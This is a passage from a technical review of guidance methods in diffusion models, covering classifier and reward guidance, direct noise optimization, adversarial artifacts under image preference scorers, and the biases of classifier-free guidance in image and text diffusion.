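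The larger CLIP provides a better evaluation than the CLIP used for guidance, but the two models are closely related and probably share errors. The results also do not show how much of the gain came from augmentation. In an experiment on generating human movement, Shen and colleagues left augmentation out because the loss was a simple formula with no neural network. The adaptive step size alone still beat FreeDoM by a wide margin on reaching targets and avoiding obstacles, so some of the improvement on images may also have come from better optimization. Shen and colleagues write that adversarial gradients cannot be fully removed without training.

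*ExpertGen* (2025) describes other training-free methods for addressing the problem. One passes the estimate through an autoencoder to keep it close to real images, and others repeat sampling steps or optimize several times within each step. *ExpertGen* attributes this complexity to the early estimates, which are so far from real images that the guidance is unreliable at most steps.

### Steadying the gradients over time

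Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues compared the guidance directions at successive sampling steps. The directions were similar with the noise-trained sports-ball classifier but almost perpendicular with the clean-image classifier. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also almost perpendicular, so the clean-image classifier was in effect adding noise.

They tried two corrections. One was to score the denoised estimate x̂. The other was ADAM, an optimization method that averages recent gradients and rescales them. The table gives FID against real pictures of the target ball, and the share of finished samples that the guiding classifier assigned to the target class:

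| Correction | Noise-trained: FID | Noise-trained: share | Clean-image: FID | Clean-image: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 96.9% | 126.5 | 15.6% |
| Denoised estimate | 38.1 | 81.3% | 103.3 | 39.1% |
| ADAM | 26.6 | 92.2% | 127.5 | 15.6% |
| Both | 34.5 | 78.1% | 24.3 | 85.9% |

Without corrections, the clean-image classifier put only 15.6% of the samples in the target class, below the 25% expected by chance. Guidance ruined the pictures without raising the classifier's score, so this was over-steering with a useless signal. Shen and colleagues recorded a different failure, in which the classifier's loss was low but the picture was wrong.

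ADAM alone made the gradient directions steadier but changed nothing else, because averaging uninformative gradients does not make them informative. Using the denoised estimate made the gradients meaningful, and with ADAM added, FID fell to 24.3. The same corrections harmed the noise-trained classifier, mostly because of the denoised estimate. These figures are rough because each rests on 64 images and every run used the guidance strength that suited the uncorrected noise-trained classifier.

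*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger follow-up that used photographs of faces. It steered generation toward the label "female" at a range of strengths, with about 50,000 images per setting. The clean-image classifier fell to chance accuracy before the noise had reached a quarter of its schedule. Scoring the denoised estimate restored most of its accuracy, but its gradients still changed more erratically between steps than those of a noise-trained classifier, so good accuracy again did not mean good gradients.

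The most effective fix was to replace the raw gradient g with a moving average, v = 0.99·v_previous + 0.01·g. The average starts near zero, so guidance is weak during the early steps, when the estimates are worst. It may work because adversarial patterns differ from step to step and cancel out, while the direction toward real features persists. With the denoised estimate and this average, the clean-image classifier reached an FID of 13.9 against real images of the target class, better than any setting of the unmodified noise-trained classifier. Without any correction, the clean-image classifier pushed the sampler so far off course that it produced no usable images.

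The method also worked on a downloaded diffusion model that generates larger faces, at 256×256 pixels. The classifier used for steering put more than 99% of the samples in the target class, and FID against that class fell by 7.5 points. Faces that would have come out male changed only slightly, toward features that the classifier associates with women. The fall in FID suggests that some of the change was real. But no second classifier or human rater checked the faces, so some of those slight changes may have raised the classifier's score without making the faces look more female.

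## Gradients of human-preference scores in images

A classifier can measure whether a picture shows a corgi, but not whether people would like it. To steer toward pictures people like, researchers replace the classifier with an image preference model. This method is the closest image counterpart to reward-guided text, because image preference models and text reward models both learn from human choices between outputs.

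### What the scorers learn

Four scorers recur in this work, and *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how each was made. PickScore is a CLIP model fine-tuned on users' choices between two generated images. HPSv2 was similarly fine-tuned on HPD v2, a large dataset of human preferences. ImageReward was also trained on human preferences, and its score covers both how well an image matches the prompt and how good it looks. The aesthetic score comes from a small network that rates an image's beauty from its CLIP features.

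The aesthetic scorer's largest limitation is that it never receives the prompt, so a beautiful picture of the wrong subject loses no points. The other three scorers receive the prompt, but raters rarely had to compare a good picture with the same picture plus a faint grain, so the training data contain little information about how such a grain should affect the score. Like the clean-image classifiers, the scorers were trained only on finished images, so they have to rate a finished image or an estimate of one.

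PickScore and HPSv2 both build on CLIP, while ImageReward builds on BLIP, a different image-and-text network. So if steering toward PickScore also raises ImageReward, that is better evidence of a real improvement than a rise in HPSv2 would be.

### Optimizing the noise

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) scores only finished images, which avoids relying on blurry early estimates. The random noise and the prompt together fully determine the picture, so the method can improve the picture by adjusting the noise. It draws the noise, runs the whole sampler, scores the result, and backpropagates the score through every denoising step to the noise. It then changes the noise slightly to raise the score and runs the sampler again. Reward fine-tuning uses much the same gradient to update the model's weights, whereas this method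 has to optimize the noise separately for each picture.

Earlier methods of this kind adjusted only the starting noise. Tang and colleagues also adjust the fresh noise that the sampler adds at each of its 50 steps. For Stable Diffusion v1.5, a widely used open image model, this raises the number of adjustable values per picture from about 16,000 to roughly 800,000. The score rises faster as a result, and the best reachable score is at least as high, because some choices of noise reproduce the older procedure.

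Direct noise optimization is closer to an adversarial attack than classifier guidance is, in that it takes dozens of gradient steps on the score of a single picture. In its basic form, it maximizes the score with no KL penalty rather than aiming for the tilted distribution. Tang and colleagues prove that every sufficiently small step raises the expected reward or leaves it unchanged. The base model constrains the result only because its sampler must still produce the picture.

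### Why unusual noise gives unrealistic images

That restraint can fail even when the reward has no errors. Tang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on points in a ring, between 0.8 and 1.2 from the center, and rewarded closeness to a point well outside it. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring and was unlike any point in the training data. The reward was a simple formula, so scoring errors could not have caused this.

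They trace this to the noise. In high dimensions, nearly all draws from a standard Gaussian have almost the same length, about √n for n numbers. For n = 16,384, the length is about 128, with a standard deviation of 0.7. An array of zeros has the highest probability density, but the region around it is so small that a sampler almost never draws from it. The denoising network was trained only on typical noise, so when the optimizer moves the noise outside that range, the network has to extrapolate, and its errors appear in the image.

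Tang and colleagues add a penalty for untypical noise. They cut the noise into m short vectors of k numbers each, with k = 2 by default, and check two properties. The average of the short vectors should be close to zero, and their covariance should be close to the identity matrix. If M₁ is the length of the average, the probability of a value that large in real Gaussian noise is at most

p₁ = 2 exp(−m M₁² / (2k)), capped at 1.

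A similar bound, p₂, covers the covariance. Because the order of independent random numbers carries no information, the method also applies both checks to randomly shuffled copies of the noise, which exposes patterns that one fixed grouping would miss. The full objective is

r(M(z)) + γ · E[log p₁ + log p₂],

where M(z) is the picture that the sampler makes from noise z, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and the average runs over the shuffles.

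The checks are sensitive. For 16,384 noise values, m = 8,192. If the optimizer adds 0.1 to each value, a tenth of the standard deviation, M₁ is about 0.14 and p₁ is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The first check would not penalize a shift of 0.01. An array of zeros passes the first check perfectly but fails the second.

To test the penalty, Tang and colleagues chose rewards that conflict with the prompt. They asked for a black animal while rewarding brightness, or for a white animal while rewarding darkness. Without the penalty, a "black duck" turned white within 50 steps. With the penalty, the reward rose a little more slowly, but the images matched their prompts better throughout, as measured by CLIP and a second image-and-text network.

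Optimizing learned preference scores caused milder problems. Tang and colleagues optimized the aesthetic score, HPSv2 and PickScore one at a time, using the other two as held-out measures. When they optimized the aesthetic score without the penalty, HPSv2 and PickScore fell, which is the pattern of reward hacking. With the penalty, neither fell, and the aesthetic score rose about as fast. The scorer was the same in both runs, so much of the damage must have depended on the untypical noise, which led the generator to make poor pictures that the aesthetic scorer did not rate lower.

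The penalty cannot remove scoring errors on pictures the base model sometimes produces, so an optimizer that searches only typical noise can still find the image equivalent of the broken text C in the three-output example.

### High-frequency patterns under PickScore

Ye and colleagues report that artifacts survive the penalty. They applied direct noise optimization to SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion v1.5, with PickScore as the reward. Over 30 steps, unnatural noise patterns appeared in finely textured parts of the pictures. They describe these patterns as adversarial examples against the reward model. PickScore for their four example images changed as follows:

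| Image | Start | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.81 | 23.82 | 23.96 | 25.07 |
| 2 | 23.46 | 25.54 | 25.10 | 26.83 |
| 3 | 22.53 | 26.05 | 26.07 | 25.57 |
| 4 | 22.85 | 25.36 | 25.92 | 26.64 |

The average preference score rose from 22.66 to 26.03 while the pictures visibly deteriorated. This is the clearest sign of adversarial artifacts under a learned preference model, but the evidence is weak. It consists of four images, none with human ratings or a second score, and comes from Ye and colleagues, who are promoting a rival method, a gradient-free search over the coarse part of the starting noise.

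In a cross-reward test, they ran five experiments, each optimizing one of CLIP score, PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, and then measured the images with the other four. Their own search generally scored higher than the competing methods on the other four as well. But the test did not include direct noise optimization, so it cannot show whether that method's higher PickScore came at the expense of the other scores.

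Ye and colleagues also derive that a small change in the starting noise affects the finished picture less the finer its pattern is. The effect is proportional to ω^(−β/2), where ω is the spatial frequency and β describes how fast the power in the model's internal image representation falls with frequency. For SDXL they measured β ≈ 1.29, so a pattern four times finer has about 60% less effect. Optimizing only the starting noise should therefore have difficulty producing fine artifacts. The derivation does not cover the noise from later steps, which Tang and colleagues also adjust. In those steps the model settles fine detail, and few denoising steps remain to smooth it. These later adjustments are a likely source of the artifacts, although Ye and colleagues did not test this by optimizing the starting noise alone.

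### Changes in style and content

A high-frequency pattern raises the score without changing what the picture shows. Steering can also exploit the reward in a different way, by visibly changing the subject, the background or the style. The score may still be accurate for what it measures. The white duck was brighter than a black one, but the reward did not include everything the user had asked for.

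The two kinds call for different remedies. Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) explain why with a proof in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*. Suppose all the data lie on a horizontal line in a plane, and the reward is x₁ + 5x₂. The raw gradient, (1, 5), points mostly away from the line, so adding it to each sampling step pushes samples off the data. Guidance can instead compute the reward on the denoised estimate and differentiate through the denoiser. A perfect denoiser always returns a point on the line, whatever the height of the noisy point, so the vertical part of the gradient is zero and only the horizontal part remains. Guo and colleagues prove the same for any data that fill a flat subspace of a larger space.

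Differentiating through the denoiser therefore filters out patterns that the denoiser would erase. The filter is imperfect for photographs, which do not form a flat subspace and contain real fine detail such as fur and grass. It does not prevent a change of style, because the model can also generate paintings and abstract designs.

Guo and colleagues saw such a change in an early test of different guidance strengths. They guided Stable Diffusion v1.5 in repeated rounds, using prompts from the 1,000 ImageNet classes and a target reward of 2, 4 or 10, where a higher target means stronger guidance. The reward rose and then leveled off, at a higher value when the guidance was stronger. As the reward rose, the images became more abstract, and stylized backgrounds replaced detailed photographic ones.

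The reward that produced these abstract images contained no human preferences. Guo and colleagues took ResNet-18, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and replaced its output layer with a single output whose weights were random. This score does not stand in for any true reward, so it cannot be hacked. The experiment shows that gradients can move the model a long way in a direction nobody chose, and that the result can be a visible change of style. It cannot show that learned preference models give abstract images higher scores. Another set of random weights might have led to something else, and Guo and colleagues did not apply a held-out measure to the pictures.

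*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of reward hacking with a learned scorer. It prompted Stable Diffusion v1.5 for an image of a fly and applied direct noise optimization to the aesthetic score. The resulting image scored highly but contained no fly. Rewarding darkness turned the images almost completely black, and a white cat from the prompt disappeared.

Zhai and colleagues argue that a penalty on the noise cannot prevent this, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. Their method, MIRA, instead penalizes an estimate of the KL divergence between the pictures produced from the optimized noise and those produced from the original noise. With the aesthetic score as the reward, they compared optimized pictures from 45 animal prompts with 900 ordinary samples from the base model, using CMMD, a distance between sets of images. The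 distance was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for direct noise optimization. CMMD and the aesthetic scorer both use CLIP features, so raising the aesthetic score tends to increase the distance even when the pictures are fine.

Human judgments are more informative. In a study with 100 participants, people chose the MIRA picture over the one from direct noise optimization in 80.3% of comparisons, although direct noise optimization had reached higher aesthetic scores. When Zhai and colleagues optimized HPSv2 on SDXL, MIRA won only 55.75% of comparisons. One explanation is that HPSv2 takes the prompt into account, so a picture that omits the subject scores lower. But the base model and the prompts also changed. Zhai and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, were also testing their own method against a competitor. Neither study of human choices compared the optimized pictures with unguided ones, so we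 can't tell whether direct noise optimization made the pictures worse.

### Whether other scores rise with the target

More recent methods use far fewer gradient steps. Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, steer FLUX.2-klein, an image model from January 2026 that needs only four sampling steps. Their method acts on the model's attention, the part of the network that determines how much each region of the picture draws on the others. At every step it does the following:

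1. Estimate the finished picture, score it, and compute how the score depends on the attention values in one late layer of the network.
2. Change those values in the direction that lowers the score, and run the remaining layers again to get a deliberately worse prediction.
3. Move the model's normal prediction v away from the worse one, v_adv, to v + w(v − v_adv), where w is the guidance strength.

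If the worse prediction loses a small amount Δ of reward, the guided prediction gains about wΔ. The gradient passes through only the model's last few layers, so generating an image takes 30 to 65% less time than with the competing reward-guided methods.

Jeon and Kim generated pictures for 5,000 captions and measured scores that the steering had not used. The results with PickScore as the target, on the smaller of two model sizes, include FreeDoM and NoiseTilt, a 2026 method that adds the reward gradient through the sampler's random noise:

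| Method | PickScore (target) | CLIP score | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 22.89 | 26.46 | 1.071 | 0.296 |
| FreeDoM | 24.21 | 26.66 | 1.107 | 0.309 |
| NoiseTilt | 24.95 | 26.60 | 1.159 | 0.316 |
| RadAG | 25.29 | 26.77 | 1.195 | 0.321 |

Every held-out score rose along with the target, which is the opposite of what happens in reward hacking. The rise in ImageReward is the strongest evidence because ImageReward uses a different underlying network. A pattern that fooled only PickScore would not have raised the other scores.

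Steering toward the aesthetic score gave more mixed results. Q-Align and NIMA are other networks that rate visual quality. SEG steers away from a version of the model with blurred attention, without using a reward.

| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | Q-Align | NIMA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.29 | 2.87 | 5.13 | 1.071 |
| SEG | 5.46 | 3.10 | 5.32 | 1.145 |
| FreeDoM | 6.15 | 3.13 | 5.41 | 1.026 |
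| RadAG | 6.52 | 3.11 | 5.33 | 1.107 |

With FreeDoM, all three measures of visual quality rose while ImageReward fell, and the same happened on the larger model. ImageReward also depends on the prompt, so the pictures probably became prettier but matched their prompts less well. This is a mild version of the missing fly. An evaluation that used only Q-Align and NIMA would not have detected it, because both score how good an image looks without considering the prompt.

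Most of RadAG's advantage over SEG on the aesthetic score, which RadAG targets, did not carry over to Q-Align or NIMA. RadAG raised the aesthetic score by 1.23 points and SEG by only 0.17, yet they ended up almost level on the other two scores. On the larger model, SEG had the higher Q-Align score, 3.47 against 3.36. RadAG's extra aesthetic score may reflect preferences particular to that scorer, or its errors.

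Jeon and Kim chose the guidance settings that gave the highest target reward on 100 separate captions, then reported results at those settings. They did not track the held-out scores as guidance strength increased, so reward hacking could begin just beyond the settings they chose. They also measured results only with neural networks, not human ratings.

A sampler problem can easily be mistaken for reward hacking, as a further experiment shows. The method can move away from a worse prediction, or it can change the attention values to raise the score and move toward the better prediction. For very small changes, the two versions have the same effect on the reward. Jeon and Kim ran both on SDXL with identical settings and PickScore as the target. Moving away from the worse prediction gave a PickScore of 24.57 and an ImageReward of 0.82, while moving toward the better one gave 22.94 and −0.05.

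Unguided SDXL scored 22.43 on PickScore and 0.76 on ImageReward, but in a larger run with stronger classifier-free guidance, so the comparison with it is rough. Against those scores, the second version's PickScore was slightly higher, but its ImageReward collapsed. The first version used the same scorer and raised PickScore further without that collapse, though someone who had seen only the second version would probably have blamed PickScore. The results differed because the changes to the attention values were too large for the two versions to remain equivalent.

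## Quality loss when no separate scorer is used

Classifier-free guidance, the standard way to make a diffusion model follow a label or a prompt, uses no separate scorer. If its images also get worse as the guidance strength rises, errors in an external scorer cannot explain all of the quality loss in classifier and reward guidance.

### The formula and its implicit classifier

Ho and Salimans trained one network to predict noise both with and without a label. During training they replaced the label with a blank at random, in 10 to 50% of the examples depending on the model. At each sampling step, the network makes a prediction with the label, ε(z, c), and one without it, ε(z). The sampler then uses

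ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z).

At w = 0, this is the ordinary conditional model. Larger values of w move the result past the conditional prediction, away from the unconditional one.

The formula comes from a classifier that nobody has to train. By Bayes' rule, p(c | z) is proportional to p(z | c) / p(z) as z varies, so

∇log p(c | z) = ∇log p(z | c) − ∇log p(z) = −[ε(z, c) − ε(z)] / σ.

Substituting this gradient into the classifier guidance formula, ε(z, c) − wσ∇log p(c | z), gives the expression for ε̃. If both noise predictions were exact, classifier-free guidance would be equivalent to classifier guidance with a perfect classifier.

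Ho and Salimans argue that the sampler cannot be attacking a separate image classifier, because the classifier-free guidance formula contains no classifier gradient. They add that a neural network's noise predictions need not be the gradient of any function, so in general there is no classifier whose probability the sampler is increasing. Their argument doesn't settle whether the difference between two imperfect predictions can misdirect the sampler in a similar way.

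### Image quality as the strength rises

Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 ImageNet images at each of many strengths between 0 and 4. At 128×128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps, the results included these:

| w | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 208.0 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 2 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

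FID was best at w = 0.3. By w = 1 it was worse than without guidance, and at w = 4 it was three times the unguided value. At 64×64 pixels, the best FID was 1.55, at w = 0.1, and it rose to 26.22 at w = 4. The Inception score rose as w increased. If the Inception score is treated as the proxy reward and FID as the held-out measure, this pattern looks like reward hacking, even though the sampler had no reward to optimize.

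At w = 3, many images had saturated colors, probably because of extrapolation. The estimate of the finished image depends linearly on the predicted noise, so guidance extrapolates that estimate too. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the network estimates a pixel at 0.8 with the label and 0.6 without it. At w = 3, the guided estimate is 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4, which is above the maximum of 1. Luo, Yao and Li (2026), in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, mention a common remedy, dynamic thresholding, which clips and rescales the estimate to limit such values.

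Guidance also changes how often each kind of image within a class appears. Exact tilting multiplies an image's probability by p(c | x)^w, which favors images that are hard to mistake for another class. Suppose half of a model's corgi pictures have a corgi probability of 0.95, and the other half, which look a little like foxes, have 0.80. At w = 3, the clearer corgis make up 63% of the output, and at w = 10 they make up 85%. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) studied this narrowing in the text-to-image models Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX-Klein-9B. As guidance strength rose, more of the samples resembled the picture the model makes when its starting noise has no coarse structure. Some variety remained even at high strengths.

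Even a perfect sampler with a perfect classifier would produce the same shift, so distinguishing intended narrowing from error again requires a case where the exact answer is known.

### Damage with perfect predictions

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) analyzes data simple enough for the noise predictions to be exact. In one example, two classes occupy separate intervals on a line. Every point in the target interval belongs to its class with probability 1, and 1 to any power is still 1, so exact tilting leaves the distribution within the class unchanged at every w. The paper proves that strong guidance nevertheless crowds nearly all samples against the edge of the interval farthest from the other class, so all of the lost variety is due to sampler bias.

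The bias arises because guidance tilts the noisy distribution at each step, whereas the stated target tilts the clean one, and tilting before adding noise gives a different distribution from tilting afterward. With enough noise, even separate classes overlap, so the implicit classifier correctly gives a noisy point some probability of belonging to either class. Guidance then pushes the point away from the class that was not requested.

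Their second example shows how far the push can go. The two classes are Gaussians with variance 1, centered at 1 and −1, and the sampler steers toward the class at 1. With the deterministic sampler that they study, the noisy value z follows

dz/dα = 1 + 2w · p(other class | z),

where α, the proportion of clean signal, rises from 0 to 1. The 1 moves the cloud of samples from 0 to its proper center, and the second term is the guidance. At the start both classes are equally likely, so guidance multiplies the speed by 1 + w. The extra push fades only when z is far from the other class, and no term pulls z back.

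At w = 3, the median guided sample ends at about 2.3, while exact tilting would put the median at about 1.5. At w = 100, the guided median is about 10, while exact tilting would put it at about 2.6. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for large w, the guided samples move outward roughly in proportion to √w.

With many classes in many dimensions, samples crowd toward an edge only for classes on the outer surface of the data, according to *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025). With two classes on a line, both are on the surface.

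### Many dimensions and many classes

Real images have thousands of dimensions, and *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* shows in theory that guidance reproduces the correct distribution when the number of dimensions is high enough. An earlier version, *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), attributes this to guidance acting early, while the sample is still settling into a class. Once the class is clear, the implicit classifier's gradient vanishes, and the conditional model can correct any overshoot in the remaining steps.

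That result assumes few classes. In *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models*, Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2026) let the number of classes grow with the dimension d, again with exact predictions. If the number grows more slowly than exponentially in d, the distortions vanish as d increases. If it grows exponentially, they persist, because the classes stay mixed until late in sampling and too little time remains to correct the overshoot. They argue that text prompts are closer to the exponential case. Combining three to five of ImageNet's roughly one thousand concepts already gives an enormous number of possible prompts.

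When the number of classes is infinite, the classes merge into one broad Gaussian and the sampling equation has an exact solution. If the variance within each class is 0.5 and the class centers have variance 1, then w = 3 gives:

| Distribution | Mean, as a multiple of the class center | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional model, no guidance | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Exact tilting | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 1.48 | 0.11 |

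Ventura and colleagues compare guided samples with the unguided class, so they count the whole change as distortion. In this example, though, exact tilting would cause about 85% of the lost variance and 70% of the shift in the mean. Sampler bias accounts for the rest, whereas it accounted for the whole change in the example with two separate intervals. Its share depends on how much the classes overlap in the clean data.

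They also tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50 prompts, generating 20 images for each. As w rose, the average image features moved farther from the class and the images became more alike, as the theory predicts. Their remedy keeps guidance strong early in sampling and makes w negative later, which spreads the samples out again. With negative guidance in the last 70% of the steps, the images were more varied than those from other schedules and matched their prompts about as well.

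### Whether the implicit classifier is a flawed scorer

Classifier-free guidance arguably does have a scorer, since its implicit classifier assigns a probability to every image. This classifier is built from learned predictions, so it makes errors, and strong guidance might exploit them as it exploits a reward model's errors. In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025), strong guidance on a small one-dimensional dataset pushed samples away from the boundary between the classes, where a classifier is uncertain.

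The formula also amplifies errors. If the two noise predictions had independent errors of the same size, the guided prediction's error at w = 3 would be √(4² + 3²) = 5 times as large as either one. In practice, one network makes both predictions, so part of the error cancels in the subtraction.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that small errors in the network's predictions can ruin the samples. Under strong guidance, a sample in the two-interval example first swings past the edge of the data and then returns. Noisy training images rarely fall in this outer region, so errors there barely affect the network's average error. The researchers construct predictions with an arbitrarily small average error that still prevent nearly every sample from returning. Better training helps very little in this worst case. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, reducing the squared error from 10⁻¹⁰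 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ raises the guidance strength at which the proof applies by only about 30%. *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance* (2026) finds that guided samples almost always stay close to the real data when the predictions are exact.

Luo and colleagues identify prediction errors that are invisible in unguided samples. For example, an error might rotate every point in a round cloud slightly around the center, which moves individual points but leaves the cloud's shape unchanged. If guidance shifts the cloud to one side, the same rotation around the original center moves the whole cloud. For a family of Gaussian mixtures with errors of this sort, they compare guidance using learned predictions with guidance using exact ones at the same strength. As the strength grows, the hidden errors come to account for nearly all of the KL divergence between the two results. A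 network can therefore produce good unguided samples and still fail under strong guidance. On CIFAR-10, filtering out this part of the error seemed to preserve object shapes better, but the comparison was only visual.

The objection is partly right, because prediction errors can push strongly guided samples away from the data, and this can reasonably be described as exploiting a flawed implicit classifier. But guidance still removes variety in the two-interval example, where the predictions are exact and the implicit classifier is perfect.

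### The same guidance in text

Masked diffusion language models can use nearly the same formula on text. They start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over many steps, in no fixed order. At each step the network computes logits, the raw numbers it converts into token probabilities. Guidance adds w times the difference between the logits computed with the prompt and those computed without it. This multiplies a token's probability by (p_with / p_without)^w.

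The ratio can favor odd tokens. Suppose one token has probability 0.5 with the prompt and 0.4 without it, and another has 0.01 with the prompt and 0.0001 without it. The first token is 50 times as likely as the second without guidance. At w = 1, their weights are 0.625 and 1, so the rare token becomes the more likely one. If the network underestimated the rare token's probability without the prompt, and the correct value was 0.001, its weight should have been only 0.1.

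Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, measured the effect of w on LLaDA-Instruct, an open model of this type. They used 13 tasks with 200 prompts each, such as writing a text that contains given keywords, has a set length or uses no commas. At each strength they generated 24 outputs per prompt and recorded how often the output met the constraint. For seven of the tasks, they also measured perplexity with GPT-2, a separate language model. Three tasks show the pattern:

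| Task | Measure | w = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three keywords | Perplexity | 43 | 32 | 37 | 45 | 63 | 124 |
| Three keywords | Success | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Length | Perplexity | 255 | 121 | 125 | 257 | 675 | 1,364 |
| Length | Success | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | Perplexity | 84 | 31 | 36 | 53 | 70 | 132 |
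| Sentiment | Success | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Perplexity was lowest at w = 0.5 on all seven tasks, and at w = 4 it was 3.6 to 11.2 times that minimum. Mild guidance made the text more fluent than no guidance, much as a little guidance improved FID in images. Success also peaked below w = 4 on every task, although it fell by only 0.01 on the comma-avoidance task. On 9 of the 13 tasks, success at w = 4 was still higher than without guidance, so fluency suffered much more than success did. The sampler used neither perplexity nor success, and there was no reward model.

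### Switching guidance off early

Zhou and colleagues also tested guiding only the early steps as a remedy. For each prompt, they generated part of a text with guidance, then completed it many times with guidance and many times without, to find the earliest point at which they could stop guidance with almost no loss of success. On most tasks, the median point was between 16% and 42% of the way through generation. At that point, more than half of the positions were typically still blank.

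Zhou and colleagues then ran new generations at w = 2 on 905 prompts for which guidance helped and such a stopping point existed. Stopping guidance at that point, rather than continuing it throughout, reduced perplexity from 123 to 85 and success from 0.83 to 0.82. Late guidance therefore harmed fluency while adding almost nothing to success. The comparison somewhat favors stopping early, because they selected these prompts and tuned the stopping point for each one.

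### Compounding token shifts

Like a standard language model, LLaDA-Instruct normally never revises a token it has written. In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues took failed outputs from 396 prompts, blanked three positions that the model had already filled, and let guided generation continue. Success rose from 0.23 without blanking to about 0.4. Different rules for choosing which positions to blank worked about equally well, so the benefit seems to come mainly from being able to revise at all.

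In models that generate text from left to right, changing a token also changes the prefix for every later prediction. If guidance introduces one harmful token per 1,000 on average, 82% of 200-token answers will contain none. At one per 100, that share falls to 13%.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observed a difference of this kind in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it predicts a token. Their method, LoopCD, computes logits after the first pass (z₁) and the last pass (z_R), then decodes from z_R + ω(z_R − z₁). This has the same form as classifier-free guidance, but the weaker prediction comes from stopping after one pass instead of leaving out the prompt.

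A wide range of guidance strengths helped when the model only scored ready-made answers to multiple-choice questions, with the best results near ω = 0.5. The best range was 0.2 to 0.3 when the model wrote its own answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 1.4-billion-parameter model Ouro lost 8 percentage points of accuracy at ω = 0.8 and 20 at ω = 1. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it lost 10 and 22 points at the same two strengths.

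Liu and colleagues attribute the narrower range to early token shifts that compound. This explanation fits the evidence, but the written tasks also differed from the multiple-choice ones in subject and difficulty. Strong guidance caused some harm even without compounding. On the multiple-choice questions where Ouro was least confident, the gain fell from 6.4 points at ω = 0.5 to 3.9 at ω = 1 because guidance began to overturn correct answers.

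Their remedy multiplies the maximum guidance strength ω at each token by 1 − (p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. If these are 0.90 and 0.05, guidance runs at 15% of ω, and if they are equal, it runs at full strength. With this rule, accuracy still improved when ω was between 0.5 and 1, where a fixed strength overshot.

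## Sampling errors that look like reward hacking

Classifier-free guidance can crowd samples together even when all its predictions are exact. Guidance with a separate scorer can overshoot even when the reward is correct, which Dandapanthula and Boffi attribute to how common algorithms estimate the steering term.

### The exact steering term and its estimate

Let X_t be the unfinished sample at time t, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished sample X₁). To sample from the tilted distribution, guidance must add a multiple of this gradient at each step:

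∇ log h_t(z), where h_t(z) = E[exp(λ r(X₁)) | X_t = z].

Because the average over all possible endings is too costly to compute, practical methods draw k of them from the base model and substitute the "plug-in" estimate

ĥ_t(z) = (1/k) Σ exp(λ r(X₁⁽ⁱ⁾)), summed over the k endings.

Every ending costs extra computation, so k is usually small.

This estimate of h is correct on average, but guidance needs the gradient of log h. With k = 1, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the sampler follows the gradient of λ r for one random ending. Over many small steps the randomness averages out, so the sampler in effect follows the gradient of the average reward, E[λ r(X₁) | X_t], when it should follow the gradient of log E[exp(λ r(X₁)) | X_t].

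The two differ most while the outcome is still uncertain. Suppose the possible endings are Gaussian with mean m and variance v, and the reward is −(X₁ − a)², which is highest at a. As m changes, the two quantities have these slopes:

- exact: −2λ(m − a) / (1 + 2λv)
- one sample: −2λ(m − a)

The one-sample version overestimates the slope by a factor of 1 + 2λv. The exact slope is gentler because the exponential gives most of the weight to endings near a, whereas a plain average counts every ending equally. The current position therefore matters less in the exact version.

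Scoring the denoised estimate, as FreeDoM does, leads to the same bias, because the estimate is the mean of the possible endings and, for this reward, the slope of r at the mean is again −2λ(m − a). *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) notes that most steering methods replace the log-average of the exponential with the average reward, and then replace the average reward with the reward of the average ending. In a test on two-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, the predicted endings were fairly accurate at low noise but essentially random at the highest noise levels. The predictions are therefore least reliable early in sampling, when the push is also most excessive.

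A classifier trained on noisy images avoids this error at a guidance strength of 1. Its output p(c | z) is the average of p(c | X₁) over the possible endings, which equals h when the reward is the log-probability of the class. This may be another reason, besides their smoother gradients, that such classifiers guide better than classifiers trained on clean images.

### How far the samples overshoot

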